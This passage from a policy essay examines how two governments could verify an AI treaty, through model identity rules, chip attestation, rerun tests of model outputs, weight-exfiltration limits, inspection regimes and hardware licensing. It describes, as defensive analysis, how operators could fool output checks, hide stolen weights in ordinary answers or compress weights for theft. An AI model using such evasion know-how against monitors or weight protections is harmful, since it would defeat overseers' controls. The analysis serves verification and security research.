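| Run only approved models | Checks of what each declared chip holds in memory, and reruns of sampled answers | Models running on undeclared chips |
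| Do not publish or transfer a model | A search for public copies, records of outgoing data, export licenses | A private handover on a drive |
| Protect a model from theft | Site inspections and test attacks | A theft that has already succeeded |
| Delete a model or stop using it | Wiped machines, and records of what the chips have loaded since | A copy kept somewhere else |

### When are two models the same?

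Each of these promises has to identify the model it covers. The simplest way is to hash the weights file. But the hash changes if a single weight changes, or if someone saves the same weights in a different file format, so the parties would also have to agree on a format.

Developers often alter weights. They fine-tune a model by training it a little more on new examples, compress it by storing each weight with fewer bits, and merge two similar models by averaging their weights. They also distill a model by training a new one on its answers. All four results count as new models under a rule based on exact hashes.

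A rule against forbidden weights should clearly cover compressed copies, which can do nearly everything the original can. It should also cover most fine-tuned copies, since a few days of extra training leave most of a model's abilities intact and may remove its safeguards. Merging is trickier because the result descends from two models, one of which might be approved and the other forbidden. If the rule covered only models made mostly from forbidden weights, developers could avoid it by mixing in more approved weights, so any contribution from a forbidden model should probably count.

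A rule based on descent would handle these three cases by covering any model whose weights were computed starting from the original's. It would not cover distilled models, which share no weights with the original and may be a different size. Extending the rule to models trained on the original's answers would cover distilled models, but also a great many models whose developers had merely collected web pages containing chatbot text.

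The best way to define a model depends on whether the rule permits listed models or bans them. If chips may run only models whose hashes are on an approved list, someone who changes one weight gains nothing, because the altered model isn't approved. If a treaty instead bans a list of hashes, the same change produces a model the ban doesn't cover. Exact hashes therefore suit permissions, although developers would need a new entry for every update. A ban needs a rule that also covers models derived from the banned ones.

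Proving that one model descends from another is much harder than checking that two hashes match. An honest developer can show inspectors the training transcript. Otherwise, inspectors may have to rely on clues such as configuration files. Homeland Security Newswire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* describes a case from Japan, where Rakuten AI 3.0 launched in March 2026 as the country's largest model, with some government funding. Its configuration files showed that Rakuten had built it on DeepSeek V3, a Chinese open-weight model. A government hiding a forbidden model would edit those files first. Owners can also hide a pattern in the weights in advance. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) found that this takes few resources and is a fairly robust way to trace stolen copies, but an inspector would need access to the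 suspect weights to look for the pattern.

### Registries and the contents of a chip's memory

The model registry that Harack and colleagues describe would list each model's fingerprint, its developer, the tests it had undergone and their results. It would also list the total compute used to produce the model, including the compute used for any earlier models that went into it, so developers would have to record which earlier models each model was built from.

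*AI Model Registries* (McKernon et al., 2024) recommends national registries that governments run directly and that are compatible with international standards. Developers who failed to register would pay a fine set as a share of their annual turnover, and businesses using a frontier model would have to verify that it was registered. These measures could work well against companies, but they would do little about a government's own secret model, because it would have no outside customers to check the registry and the government has no turnover on which to base a fine.

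A registry also doesn't show what is running on a particular chip. To show this, Harack and colleagues propose fingerprint attestation, in which a chip proves that it has a specific model in memory. A simple version uses existing security features, but it relies on a secret key inside the chip, and two rivals might not trust each other's chips.

Their alternative relies on speed. An inspector sends a chip a random challenge that it can answer only by doing a calculation on the declared weights, and the chip must answer within about 50 milliseconds. A chip running something else would need at least several seconds to load those weights, so it would miss the deadline. The inspector would challenge all the declared chips at once so that one couldn't answer for another. Cheating would therefore require a second set of equally fast chips with the declared model already loaded.

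No one has yet designed a challenge that barely interrupts normal work and can't be answered with a shortcut. Checking the answers also requires a copy of the weights. Harack and colleagues would keep that copy in a neutral data center, which adds another place where the weights could be stolen.

A chip could also keep a tenancy ledger, a permanent record of the fingerprint of every model it loaded and when. Inspectors could then see whether the chip had loaded a banned model since the agreement began. Harack and colleagues are unsure whether anyone could secure the ledger without relying on the chip's secret key, and suggest very frequent memory challenges as a substitute. A stricter design would require a signed license for each model before the chip could run it at full power, but they consider this speculative.

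### Did the declared model write the answer?

Inspectors can test which model a service is using by recomputing a sample of its answers, which requires no new chips. If the service mixes several types of chips and software, an exact rerun isn't possible, and inspectors need a test that tolerates small differences. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) introduces the test that Amodo is using in its pilot.

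A language model writes one token at a time by giving every possible token a score. The software then adds a random number to each score and picks the token with the highest total. The random numbers are generated from a starting value called a seed, so an inspector who knows the seed can reproduce them exactly. Rounding errors in the scores are then the only innocent reason for the inspector's result to differ from the original, and they can change which token is picked only when the highest totals are nearly tied.

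The inspector feeds the original request and the whole answer through a trusted copy of the model in one pass, which is several times faster than generating the answer again. At each position, the inspector measures how far the operator's token scored below the token the trusted copy would have chosen. A few small gaps are normal, but large gaps, or too many small ones, suggest a different model or different settings.

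Karvonen and colleagues tried this on three open models with 8 to 30 billion weights. In honest reruns, more than 98 percent of tokens matched exactly. When an operator secretly used a version compressed to four bits per weight, the test distinguished it almost perfectly from the original within 300 tokens, about a page of text. A subtler change, storing some of the model's intermediate results less precisely, took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. The operator could fool a simpler statistical test, but not this one, by adjusting how random the answers were.

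In a second version of the test, the operator also supplies compact summaries of the model's internal calculations. This version detected the four-bit model in two tokens. However, an operator could produce the text some other way, run it through the declared model afterward, and hand over genuine summaries. Those summaries would prove that the declared model had processed the text, but not that the model wrote it.

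The first version could not reliably detect a small change in the 30-billion-weight model's randomness setting when the honest answers came from two types of chip, but it could when the inspector and operator used the same equipment. Karvonen and colleagues also left one software package out of their main comparison because it produced differences as large as those from a real change to the model, even when the model was unchanged. An inspector using Nvidia chips to rerun answers from a data center with Chinese chips would probably face similar problems, so the parties should agree on which differences are acceptable before their first dispute.

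Even honest operators can fail to reproduce a model's behavior. Karvonen and colleagues cite tests by Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, which compared other companies' versions of its Kimi K2 with its own. Some were only 61 to 72 percent similar to Moonshot's version on a rough measure of how the model used outside tools.

None of the altered versions in the main experiments was a fine-tuned model, although a party to a treaty is more likely to substitute a fine-tuned model than a slightly compressed one. Heavy fine-tuning should change many answers and be easy to detect. Fine-tuning that affects only answers to a rare type of request might go undetected unless the sample included such requests.

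### Keeping the weights in the building

An owner can slow the theft of model weights by limiting how much data leaves a data center. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains that if only 10 gigabytes leave, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes over the network. Anthropic introduced preliminary limits of this kind when it released Claude Opus 4, according to its *Activating ASL-3 Protections*. It aimed its protections mainly at sophisticated criminals and other non-state attackers.

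Limiting uploads is difficult because the servers must still send customers their answers. In *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, Greenblatt (2024) predicted that the servers for a lab's most powerful model would send out at most a few orders of magnitude more data over the model's lifetime than the model contains. That would make limits practical, but a busy public service could not keep its total output below the size of its model. If the service sent out a terabyte a day, a thief who took over the entire connection could steal a one-terabyte model in a day.

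Owners can tighten the limit by compressing the answers. Greenblatt proposes putting identical copies of a weaker model inside and outside the secure network. The outside copy could predict most of each answer, so the servers would need to send only corrections. *Haiku to Opus* suggests letting the strongest model answer only very short questions from a weaker one, which would then write the full reply.

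Brown and colleagues found that a thief willing to repair a model with further training could shrink its weights at least 16-fold, which would cut the transfer time at 1 megabyte per second from 11.6 days to about 17 hours.

A thief who controls the servers might also hide data in the wording of ordinary answers. In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) use the same kind of rerun to look for this. A separate, trusted server repeats a random sample of requests, so hidden data can escape detection only if the changes it causes look like rounding error. They estimate that this leaves less than 0.5 percent of the traffic available for undetected leaks. Stealing a one-terabyte model would then take more than 200 days instead of about one.

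*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026), a follow-up paper, concludes that monitoring responses can restrict the leak but not eliminate it, because a server has to send answers. In tests on four models, 41 to 87 percent of completely honest responses contained at least one mismatch, so an alarm has to accumulate evidence over many responses. The paper's alarm typically caught the less informed of two simulated attackers within 14 responses, but some slower leaks by the better informed attacker went undetected through 250 responses.

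Rinberg and colleagues point out that stealing a model over months or years may not be worthwhile, since the model could be obsolete by the end. Obsolescence would offer much less protection under an agreement that halts frontier training than it does to a company in a fast race, because a model stolen over 200 days would still be among the best in the world. Two states that paused development would therefore need stronger protection for their existing models than they need now.

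These defenses also depend on an honest owner. Rinberg and colleagues trust the owner's logs and checking server, and assume that the thief cannot physically reach the machines. Those assumptions suit a promise to protect weights from theft, but an owner who has promised not to transfer weights could break that promise by handing an ally a drive. The other government would therefore need guards at the door and a jointly controlled network gateway, such as the one Cankaya and colleagues designed.

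Random sampling would not help much to detect a copied model even there. In the worst case considered, a facility with 100,000 chips, a one-terabyte model is less than a millionth of the yearly output. If the operator disguised the file as ordinary answers, 3,200 random checks spread evenly over the year's data would have about a one-in-400 chance of hitting any of it. Sampling works against forbidden training because training, unlike copying a model, uses a noticeable share of a facility's capacity.

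Inspectors also cannot rely on links slow enough to hinder training to prevent transfers of model weights. At 51 megabytes per second, the link from a group of 128 chips could carry a one-terabyte model in about five and a half hours. Controlling transfers would require a much lower limit on the data rate out of the whole building, or an automatic check of every outgoing message.

### Protection against a government

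*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft written with security staff from frontier labs, is the most detailed plan for resisting theft by states. Security Level 5, a term from a RAND report, means that a system could plausibly withstand top-priority operations by the world's most capable states. The draft assumes attacks comparable to the work of 1,000 experts over several years, with a budget of up to $1 billion.

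The proposed design would keep the weights in "weight enclaves", each of which would sit inside a single building and run only code that the owner had tested and signed. A physical limit on outgoing data would prevent theft even if the other defenses failed, and larger transfers would require encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues want labs to be able to reach this level of security by 2028 or 2029. Some of the necessary hardware is missing. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, memory protection depends on a separate processor, and commercial security designs don't cover physical attacks.

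RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes a narrower design for sites that only run finished models. RAND judges that proven technology is enough to build such a site today, but it would have limited connections, fixed software and very restricted access. RAND therefore recommends the design for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, not general use.

An enclave in one building with few exits would also be easier for a rival's inspectors to watch. They could examine the walls, check the data limit and see the results of test attacks. But copying the weights leaves the original file in place, so even a perfect inspection could not establish that nobody had copied them earlier. The inspectors would also work for the government most likely to want the weights.

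### Deleting a model or no longer using it

A promise to delete model weights is the hardest to verify. The memory wipes that Amodo has tested could show that a declared machine no longer held a model, but they could not rule out a backup in another building, a drive in a safe, or a copy stolen years earlier. To find such copies, inspectors would have to rely on former staff and intelligence agencies, but a government could hide a drive with the help of very few people.

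It is easier to check that a government has stopped using a model than that it has deleted every copy. Serving a frontier model to many people takes a large number of chips, and inspectors can ask which models are loaded on the declared chips. They are much less likely to notice small-scale use, because the verification layers Baker and colleagues propose apply to thousands of high-end chips running for months, and small-scale use takes far less. A government that kept a copy could also bring it back into service the day it left the agreement, without training a new one.

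A promise to delete weights therefore gives little assurance without a reliable count of chips. If the chips are reliably counted, a hidden copy matters less, because its owner can't use it at large scale without taking chips away from declared work.

### Weights that anyone can download

Publishing weights is the easiest violation to detect, because the other government can download the file and compare its hash. It is also the hardest to repair. Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* explains that a developer can't limit how others use released weights on their own servers, and that withdrawing a release has no practical effect once copies are online. In Iklé's terms, no restorative measure is available. The injured government could respond by releasing its own models, but that would make things worse if the danger came from other parties using the models.

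A two-state agreement could therefore apply only to future releases. Non-parties also hold many existing copies. According to Homeland Security Newswire, Singapore's flagship model and a government-funded Japanese model are built on Alibaba's Qwen. The United States and China could not promise to delete either model.

China has more to lose from a ban on new releases. Transpacifica reports that Chinese labs produce nearly all of the world's up-to-date open language models, and ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) says openness has won them trust and users abroad. President Xi has encouraged open source without conditions, though China's planning ministry has tied it to compliance systems.

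China has begun to consider restricting exports of advanced models. On 16 October 2026, two ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's export control list, 23 of them related to AI. Shivam (2026) reports in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* that the thresholds for models include 10^26 FLOP of training compute, two trillion parameters, and a place in the world's top ten on relevant rankings. The ministries accepted comments until 15 November. The final list is pending, but companies already have to register exports of the listed technologies. ChinaTalk notes that what counts as exporting a model is less clear than what counts as exporting metal.

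The draft does not amount to a ban on open models. In *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, Thorbecke reads the draft as a sign that Beijing can shut off the supply of open models but isn't doing so now. Some companies have become more cautious anyway. In *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, Ding and Anderson report that Alibaba released its latest flagship Qwen model without the weights, and that Tencent and Moonshot reduced their models' hacking abilities.

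The problem of identity also affects the proposed thresholds. A company could distill a controlled model into one with far fewer than two trillion parameters. A model also drops out of the top ten when better ones appear, even though its copies are as capable as before. Training compute is the most useful of the three measures for a treaty, if it includes the compute used for a model's ancestors.

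By contrast, the Trump administration's AI action plan of July 2025 called for "leading open models founded on American values", according to Hindustan Times' *China’s Lead in Open-Source AI Jolts Washington and Silicon Valley*. In 2026 the debate in Washington was over whether to ban Chinese models or restrict them. But American companies have withheld some of their most capable systems. Ding and Anderson report that Anthropic kept its Mythos Preview model out of general release because of its hacking abilities and gave it only to selected organizations for defensive work.

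A complete ban on open release therefore looks unlikely, since both governments see open models as a way to gain influence. They might more easily agree not to publish models with particular dangerous abilities. Both have reason to worry about misuse. The security company CrowdStrike found that hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organizations in 14 countries. China's new export register could give Beijing the records to enforce such a rule on its own companies, and the United States would need some equivalent.

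### Learning from a rival's answers

Distillation, which trains a new model on another model's answers, avoids nearly all of these controls. The original weights don't have to be copied, and the new model has a different hash and no watermark from them. Outbound-data limits can reduce the number of answers, but a public service has to send answers to its users. China's draft would restrict copying a model's weights, but it would still allow distillation because it exempts access through websites, apps and programming interfaces.

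Brown and colleagues note that distilled models, trained only on another model's answers, typically fall well short of the original. Thiergart and colleagues nevertheless include outputs among the assets that a lab should protect. A lab can protect the outputs of a model used only by its own researchers, but not those of a model with millions of customers.

An inspector looking for distillation would start with the training data, which the MIRI draft would let inspectors examine for larger runs. Harack and colleagues suggest that a complete record of a model's outputs might one day let inspectors recognize its text elsewhere, even after some changes, but they do not address the technical problem. Finding a rival model's text in the data would not prove a violation, because so much of that text is on the public web. The parties would have to define the offense as deliberate, large-scale collection.

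If an agreement left out distillation, a government could promise never to take its rival's weights and still acquire some of the same abilities by training a model on the answers its rival's model gave to enough questions. If the agreement covered distillation, each government would have to police its own companies' training data and let the other side check. A limit on training compute would be less intrusive and would partly restrict distillation, because the new model still has to be trained. It would restrict distillation more if it also counted the compute that the rival's chips used to produce the answers.

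## Who inspects, how secrets are protected and what leaving would cost

Inspectors at a rival's data centers need evidence of what its chips did. That evidence may include the weights of its best models, its training methods, or its military uses of AI. A government could therefore comply with a limit on training and still refuse the inspections that would prove its compliance.

### Why a government with nothing to hide may refuse inspectors

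Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this conflict between transparency and security is the main obstacle to arms control of any kind. They point out that arming is expensive and that rivals could in principle negotiate the same outcome without paying for the weapons, but seldom do. Fear of secret cheating doesn't fully explain this, in their view, because a state could dispel that fear by letting in as many inspectors as its rival wanted.

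Their model has a state that might arm, the prover, and a state that watches it, the verifier. The argument runs as follows.

1. Both states can gain from a deal, because arming and the response to it waste resources.
2. The prover will keep the deal only if the verifier is likely enough to catch it cheating. This sets a minimum level of monitoring.
3. If satellites and spies reach that minimum, the deal needs no inspectors.
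4. If they don't, the prover must give the verifier access, and enough access will always reach the minimum.
5. Access also reveals other secrets that would help the verifier in a war or an arms race. This sets a maximum, above which the verifier would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the deal.
6. If the minimum is above the maximum, no deal is possible.

Without the fifth premise, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. A verifier that saw everything would detect cheating at once and could respond as it would have without a deal, so signing would leave it no worse off.

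The minimum comes from an inequality. Let λ be the chance that a secret effort succeeds in one period, and τ the chance that the verifier detects an effort that hasn't yet succeeded. S is the total saving from the deal, G is the cheater's gain from success, and k is the cost of trying. Leaving out the discounting of future payoffs and any extra punishment that inspections make possible, the deal can hold if

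[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k.

With made-up values of S = 20, G = 100 and k = 1, the verifier needs at least a 39 percent chance of detection if λ is 0.1, and at least 94 percent if λ is 0.2. The model also limits the verifier's gain from exploiting what inspections reveal to at most S − (λG − k), which drops from 11 to 1 when λ doubles. Faster cheating therefore raises the required chance of detection and lowers the limit on the verifier's gain.

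Coe and Vaynman find the pattern in Iraq after the Gulf War, among the great powers between the world wars, and in the Cold War. Those arms races account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries. The cases show that the problem is common and serious, but three chosen settings can't establish how often it decides the outcome. In an online appendix, they extend the model to two states that can both arm, as the United States and China can, and the main results hold.

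### Do the premises hold for data centers?

The premises about monitoring mostly hold. Outsiders can find a large data center but can't reliably tell what its chips are doing, so the verifier needs access. Cheating can also be quick, especially under a limit as low as MIRI's, and this raises the minimum access the verifier needs.

The risk of letting inspectors into a site depends on what else is there. Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be fairly safe at sites owned by civilian firms in an open society, but dangerous at military sites in a closed one. A commercial data center may serve both civilian customers and the military. Harack and colleagues advise governments to keep AI equipment away from other sensitive facilities so that later inspections reveal less.

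For military chips, Harack and colleagues suggest data centers in shipping containers, an idea they call highly speculative. Both sides would inspect and seal a container, and its owner would then hide it while it kept reporting. A verifier might still find it by setting off a minor earthquake or an electromagnetic pulse and timing when the container's sensors registered the event.

AI is in one respect a harder case than the weapons in the model. Seeing a missile factory may help a rival plan an attack but doesn't give it missiles, whereas an inspector who copied an AI system's weights would have the system itself.

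The model also assumes that the verifier never accuses an honest state of cheating. Coe and Vaynman note that a deal becomes harder to sustain as false alarms become more likely, and the power sensors and recomputation tests proposed for data centers produce false alarms.

The fifth premise is the one engineers may be able to weaken. A computer can examine secret data, report only whether the data passed, and then be wiped. Harack and colleagues point out that a check involves no trade-off if it reveals only compliance, or only what the rival's spies already know. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles relied partly on a sensor that could identify a banned missile without exposing the design of permitted ones. For AI, then, how severe the trade-off is depends largely on whether two rivals can trust the same machine to do the checking.

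### Four kinds of inspector

Under direct inspection, the United States and China would each send inspectors to the other's data centers. Harack and colleagues expect verifiers to prefer this arrangement because it gives them the most reliable information. Provers prefer other arrangements because the inspectors work for their rival. Escorts help, and Baker and colleagues note that they have accompanied nuclear inspectors for decades.

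A government could instead have its own regulator inspect its companies, while an outside body checked only that the regulator applied the agreed standards. States already govern civil aviation, shipping and finance in similar ways. This would keep secrets inside the country. The regulator could catch a company acting alone, but because it works for the government, nobody could rely on it to expose a secret state project.

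Domestic regulators could still help establish who was responsible for a violation. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring governments to report violations on their own territory, which they should usually notice before foreigners do. If foreign inspectors found a large training run that the host government had not reported, they would have some reason to think it was complicit.

A third state could also inspect both rivals and tell each only whether the other was complying. In principle this removes the trade-off, but Coe and Vaynman give two reasons why it often fails in practice. Each rival may doubt that the third state would report cheating by a friend, and may fear that the other rival has spies among the inspectors, as the United States reportedly had in the UN commission that inspected Iraq. Access to both countries' frontier models would make the third state an even more attractive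 target for spies, and its own engineers would learn a great deal from the models.

A joint agency would employ inspectors from all the parties under common procedures. An agency with only two parties could collect evidence but might deadlock over how to interpret it, like the two-member council in MIRI's draft. Harack and colleagues think institutions are most useful for complicated protocols among three or more states, and take no position on whether an AI agreement needs an institution.

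If every party inspects every other, two parties need two sets of inspections, three need six, and six need 30. A single shared agency would need only one set per party. Each additional party also brings another intelligence service that might exploit the visits and another government that must approve every monitoring device.

Secret evidence is also harder to use in a larger group, because a state that detects cheating must convince the other members. Coe and Vaynman cite Carnegie and Carson's finding that a state that discloses another's cheating may lose its ability to detect future cheating.

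If the agreement covers only the United States and China, direct inspection with mandatory reporting by each government looks like the simplest arrangement. They would still need some joint technical staff, because the most sensitive checks require equipment that neither side fully controls.

### A data center on neutral ground

Harack and colleagues propose doing those checks in a neutral data center that both governments would build, maintain and guard together, ideally in a country not closely aligned with either. Engineers from both sides would examine the building and its hardware before use, then monitor them with cameras and other sensors. Construction could plausibly begin at once. The parties might convert an existing building instead, but they would have to check every part of it.

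The prover would send in encrypted copies of the models, training data and logs to be checked. The verifier would send in its tests and keep some of them secret so that the prover couldn't prepare a model to pass them. Both governments would review the program that runs the tests on the prover's files. The computers would confirm that the files matched the hashes the verifier already held, then run the tests. Only the results would leave the computers, and both governments would see them. The computers would then delete the prover's files.

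In normal operation, nothing could enter or leave without both governments' consent. Each government might also keep the right to wipe or destroy every memory device in the building, in case someone attacked it. That right would protect secrets, but it would also let either government stop the checks at any time. The host country could also seize the building or keep staff out. Harack and colleagues suggest having several sites in different countries, so that no host could extract concessions by threatening a shutdown.

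Limiting the output to pass or fail protects large files very well. Each verdict carries one bit, so a verifier would need 8 trillion verdicts to extract a one-terabyte model. But one bit can reveal a valuable fact, such as whether a model was trained on data from a particular weapons program. The prover therefore wants to see the tests, while the verifier wants to hide them. Harack and colleagues propose letting each side run automated checks on the other's hidden material, but this helps only if the checks can recognize a well-disguised question.

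When automated tests gave an unclear answer, a human assessor could look at selected data and send out one bit per judgment, perhaps by raising a flag visible from outside the building. Because assessors would remember what they saw, they might be barred for some years from working for any government or major AI company. In an extreme case, an assessor might have to live in isolation for years. Harack and colleagues think that would usually be unworkable, but that a state might accept it to save an important agreement.

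Baker and colleagues describe a "trusted cluster" that needs neither neutral ground nor chips that both sides trust. The verifier would supply, secure and operate the computers. The prover would control the room around them, supervise the operators, search people on their way out, and block every signal except the agreed results. Blocking radio signals might require a large metal enclosure. This division lets each government guard against what it fears most, which is a dishonest calculation for the verifier and leaked secrets for the prover. If each government verified the other, they would need at least one such cluster for each direction.

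### What nobody has solved

Neither kind of site is secure enough yet. Harack and colleagues write that a neutral data center faces security problems with no publicly known robust solution, and that letting two rivals inspect it would make those problems harder to solve. They consider whether anyone can build one a major crux for AI verification.

Disconnecting the site from outside networks would block many attacks. But the two governments need live information from the cameras and sensors, and it is unclear how they would get it if those were disconnected too. Small transmitters are also easy to hide, and small drones could carry them in.

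The software protections are also weak. The neutral site would rely on its chips' confidential computing features. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in Intel's and AMD's versions of confidential computing and related technology. Nvidia didn't design the version in its H100 generation to withstand sophisticated physical attacks.

The chips are even harder to trust. An advanced chip has tens of billions of transistors in dozens of layers, and according to Harack and colleagues nobody knows how to image all of them without destroying the chip. Nor can anyone prove that two chips are identical. If a single altered chip among 1,000 were enough to leak the data, engineers who took apart 100 at random would have only a 10 percent chance of finding it.

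Two governments could avoid this by overseeing the manufacture of the chips together, but they would have to see the trade secrets of firms such as TSMC and Nvidia. Older, simpler chips are easier to examine. They are too slow to train frontier models but can record network traffic or read a power meter. Baker and colleagues recommend that both sides use the same simple, open design for these monitoring devices, watch their assembly, and take apart a random sample.

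Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, warn that a partner could plant a back door in jointly developed infrastructure or learn sensitive information while working on it. They still consider verification one of the more suitable subjects for joint research. They also note that in the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for the locks that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. Early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets, and starting with simple monitoring devices makes sense for the same reason.

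Ansari argues that governments should ask for equipment that shows signs of tampering rather than tamper-proof equipment. This is easier to achieve, and it is enough for inspection, because the verifier only needs to know whether tampering has occurred. It isn't enough for a device meant to stop a government from using its own chips, because a government that has decided to leave the agreement no longer cares whether its tampering is detected.

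### Putting chips where a leaver would lose them

The same facilities could also discourage governments from leaving. Harack and colleagues suggest that governments use neutral data centers to train and run models as well as check them. A government that left the agreement might then lose any chips it had placed abroad. The parties could gradually raise the share of their chips held abroad, in step with each other, so that neither took a large risk first.

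How strongly placing chips abroad deters a government from leaving depends on what happens to the other side's chips. Suppose each of two governments has a million chips and places 300,000 of them abroad. If the one that leaves forfeits its share and the other keeps its own, the leaver has 700,000 chips against its rival's million. If both lose their foreign chips when the agreement collapses, each has 700,000. The leaver has then lost money but has not fallen behind its rival, which is a weak deterrent for a government that wants to win. The agreement would need to specify who keeps what, and the host would have to honor it under pressure from a great power. The share abroad would also shrink over time unless some of each year's new chips went there.

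A newly trained model can serve as a hostage too. In another design from Harack and colleagues, the prover's hardware encrypts the finished weights with one key from each government. The prover can't use the model until the model has passed its tests in the neutral data center and the verifier has released its key. If the two governments stopped cooperating before then, the prover would presumably have to train the model again. The prover therefore has a strong reason to cooperate with inspectors, but the verifier can delay a legal model by claiming to have doubts.

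### Licenses, and who can stop whose chips

Hardware licensing would also affect chips at home. A licensed chip runs at full capacity only while it has a valid digital permit, which expires and must be renewed. Intel already sells some processors with features that customers unlock this way. Ansari describes a proposal for AI chips with thousands of small security blocks that each check the license independently. Ten thousand blocks would use less than 1 percent of an H100's transistors.

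The political effect depends on who holds the keys that sign the licenses.

| Who holds the keys to a state's chips | Who can stop the chips | What the state keeps if it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| The state itself, while its rival watches | Only the state itself | All its chips |
| Its rival | The rival | Only chips it can unlock without a license |
| Both states, and both must sign | Either state | Only chips it can unlock without a license |
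| Both states and a third party, and any two must sign | Any two key holders together | All its chips if the third party keeps signing, otherwise only those it can unlock |

The arrangement in the first row only allows inspection. The rival sees every license, so it would notice a cluster running without one, but it can't turn anything off. Baker and colleagues observe that even this creates a weak point, because an attacker who sabotaged the license-issuing machines could stop a state from using its own chips. They suggest keeping backups in highly secure places.

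Suppose instead that the United States holds the keys to China's chips and China holds the keys to America's. If China leaves, the United States stops renewing, and China's chips slow down or stop when their licenses expire. China would presumably retaliate, and American chips would stop as well. A government that wants to break out therefore can't rely on the chips it already has. Requiring both countries to sign every license has nearly the same effect. Finke describes this system of mutually held keys, and Harack and colleagues compare it to the mutual vulnerability behind nuclear deterrence.

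Expiring licenses would constrain a departing state only if they were short. A million H100s, each performing 10^15 useful operations per second, could perform about 2.6 × 10^27 operations during a 30-day license if they could all work on one training run. That is more than any published limit allows. A one-day license would still permit 8.6 × 10^25. To keep a departing state with a million chips below MIRI's limit of 10^24, licenses would have to expire within about 17 minutes. A broken connection or a cyberattack on the licensing system could then stop a country's AI services almost immediately, including those its hospitals and banks relied on.

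A government might also use its veto as leverage in unrelated disputes, threatening to switch off its rival's AI industry over tariffs or Taiwan. If every key is needed, each place that stores one becomes a target. Harack and colleagues note that if five keys are all required and stored in five places, destroying any one would prevent all future licenses. An outsider could then disable both countries' chips.

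The worst case is probably a lock that only one side can break. A government that had secretly learned to unlock its own chips could leave the agreement, withhold its rival's licenses, and be left with the only large AI data centers still working. The veto would give it the decisive lead the agreement was supposed to prevent. Harack and colleagues think that locks on server enclosures might be easy to get around, while locks built into the chips could be extremely difficult to defeat, depending on their design.

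With two key holders, each state can license itself if one signature is enough, and each can block the other if both are required. Adding a third key holder would allow a rule requiring any two signatures, so no state could license itself or block another alone. But two of them could combine against the third, so the United States and China would have to agree on a third party that neither expected to side with the other.

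Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. In a two-party agreement, if chips ran by default and both governments had to agree to stop them, the accused could veto its own punishment. If chips stopped by default and both had to agree to run them, the accuser could punish without proof. A less drastic option, which Harack and colleagues call very hypothetical, is a license that sets how fast a chip may run. A government could then answer a minor violation by slowing its rival's chips a little.

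None of this could happen soon on the chips already in use, because they lack suitable locks. Ansari finds that enforcement built into hardware is among the least mature of the mechanisms a treaty would need. An early agreement that aimed to make leaving expensive would therefore have to rely mainly on placing chips abroad, which requires no new locks.

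## Do fewer parties make an agreement easier to enforce?

The hardware that would make leaving expensive won't be ready for an early agreement, so its parties would have to rely largely on threatening to respond to each other's violations. Supporters of small agreements think such threats work best among few governments. They make four claims:

1. A few governments can reach an agreement, and amend it later, faster than many can.
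2. With few parties, the victim of a violation can tell who did it and can answer in kind.
3. So few states can build frontier AI that an agreement among them covers most of the danger.
4. In a small group, no government can leave the punishing to somebody else.

Apart from the one about frontier AI, these claims come from general work on cooperation between states. Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, starts from the fact that states can't guarantee their promises, because no authority stands above them. Study notes on adambrown.info list his reasons for thinking that the number of players matters. Each extra player makes it harder to negotiate and gather information. It also makes it more likely that some player will care little about the future and defect, and that the others will leave the punishment to one another.

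### Bargaining and amending

Two governments have one bilateral relationship to manage, six have 15, and thirty have 435. Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, quotes a calculation that fifty states could form more than two million groups of five. He thinks the calculation overstates the problem. In his own model, one state proposes a list of members and a policy for each. If any invited state refuses, another state makes a new proposal.

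Amending the rules quickly matters more for a compute limit than for most treaty rules, because the limit has to fall as algorithms improve. But a small group is only faster if its members agree. Suppose each government has a 90 percent chance of approving an amendment, independently of the others. If there are two governments and both must approve, the amendment will pass 81 percent of the time. If there are thirty and all must approve, it will pass only 4 percent of the time, but if a two-thirds majority is enough, it will almost always pass. A large group with majority voting can therefore amend its rules more easily than two governments that each hold a veto.

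But neither the United States nor China is likely to let other countries outvote it on frontier AI. If both keep a veto, majority voting among the other members can't make the agreement easier to amend than a deal between the two, and each additional veto makes it harder to amend. This is a good reason to limit the number of governments with a veto, but a much weaker reason to limit membership, since a country can accept the rules and admit inspectors without a veto over amendments.

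### Finding the violator and answering in kind

Robert Axelrod and Robert Keohane argued in *Achieving Cooperation Under Anarchy* (1985) that reciprocity can sustain cooperation between states. For it to work, states must be able to identify which state cheated and direct their retaliation at that state, and they must have enough reason to retaliate.

A violator is easiest to identify when an agreement has only two parties. Each party knows what it has done itself, so if it learns of a violation at a declared site that it didn't commit, it knows the other party is responsible. Identification is harder if the forbidden work happens in a third country, and MIRI warns that a party could secretly move research to a state outside the agreement. A hidden cluster there might belong to the other party, to the host government, or to a company acting alone. An agreement with fewer members leaves more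 countries where this could happen.

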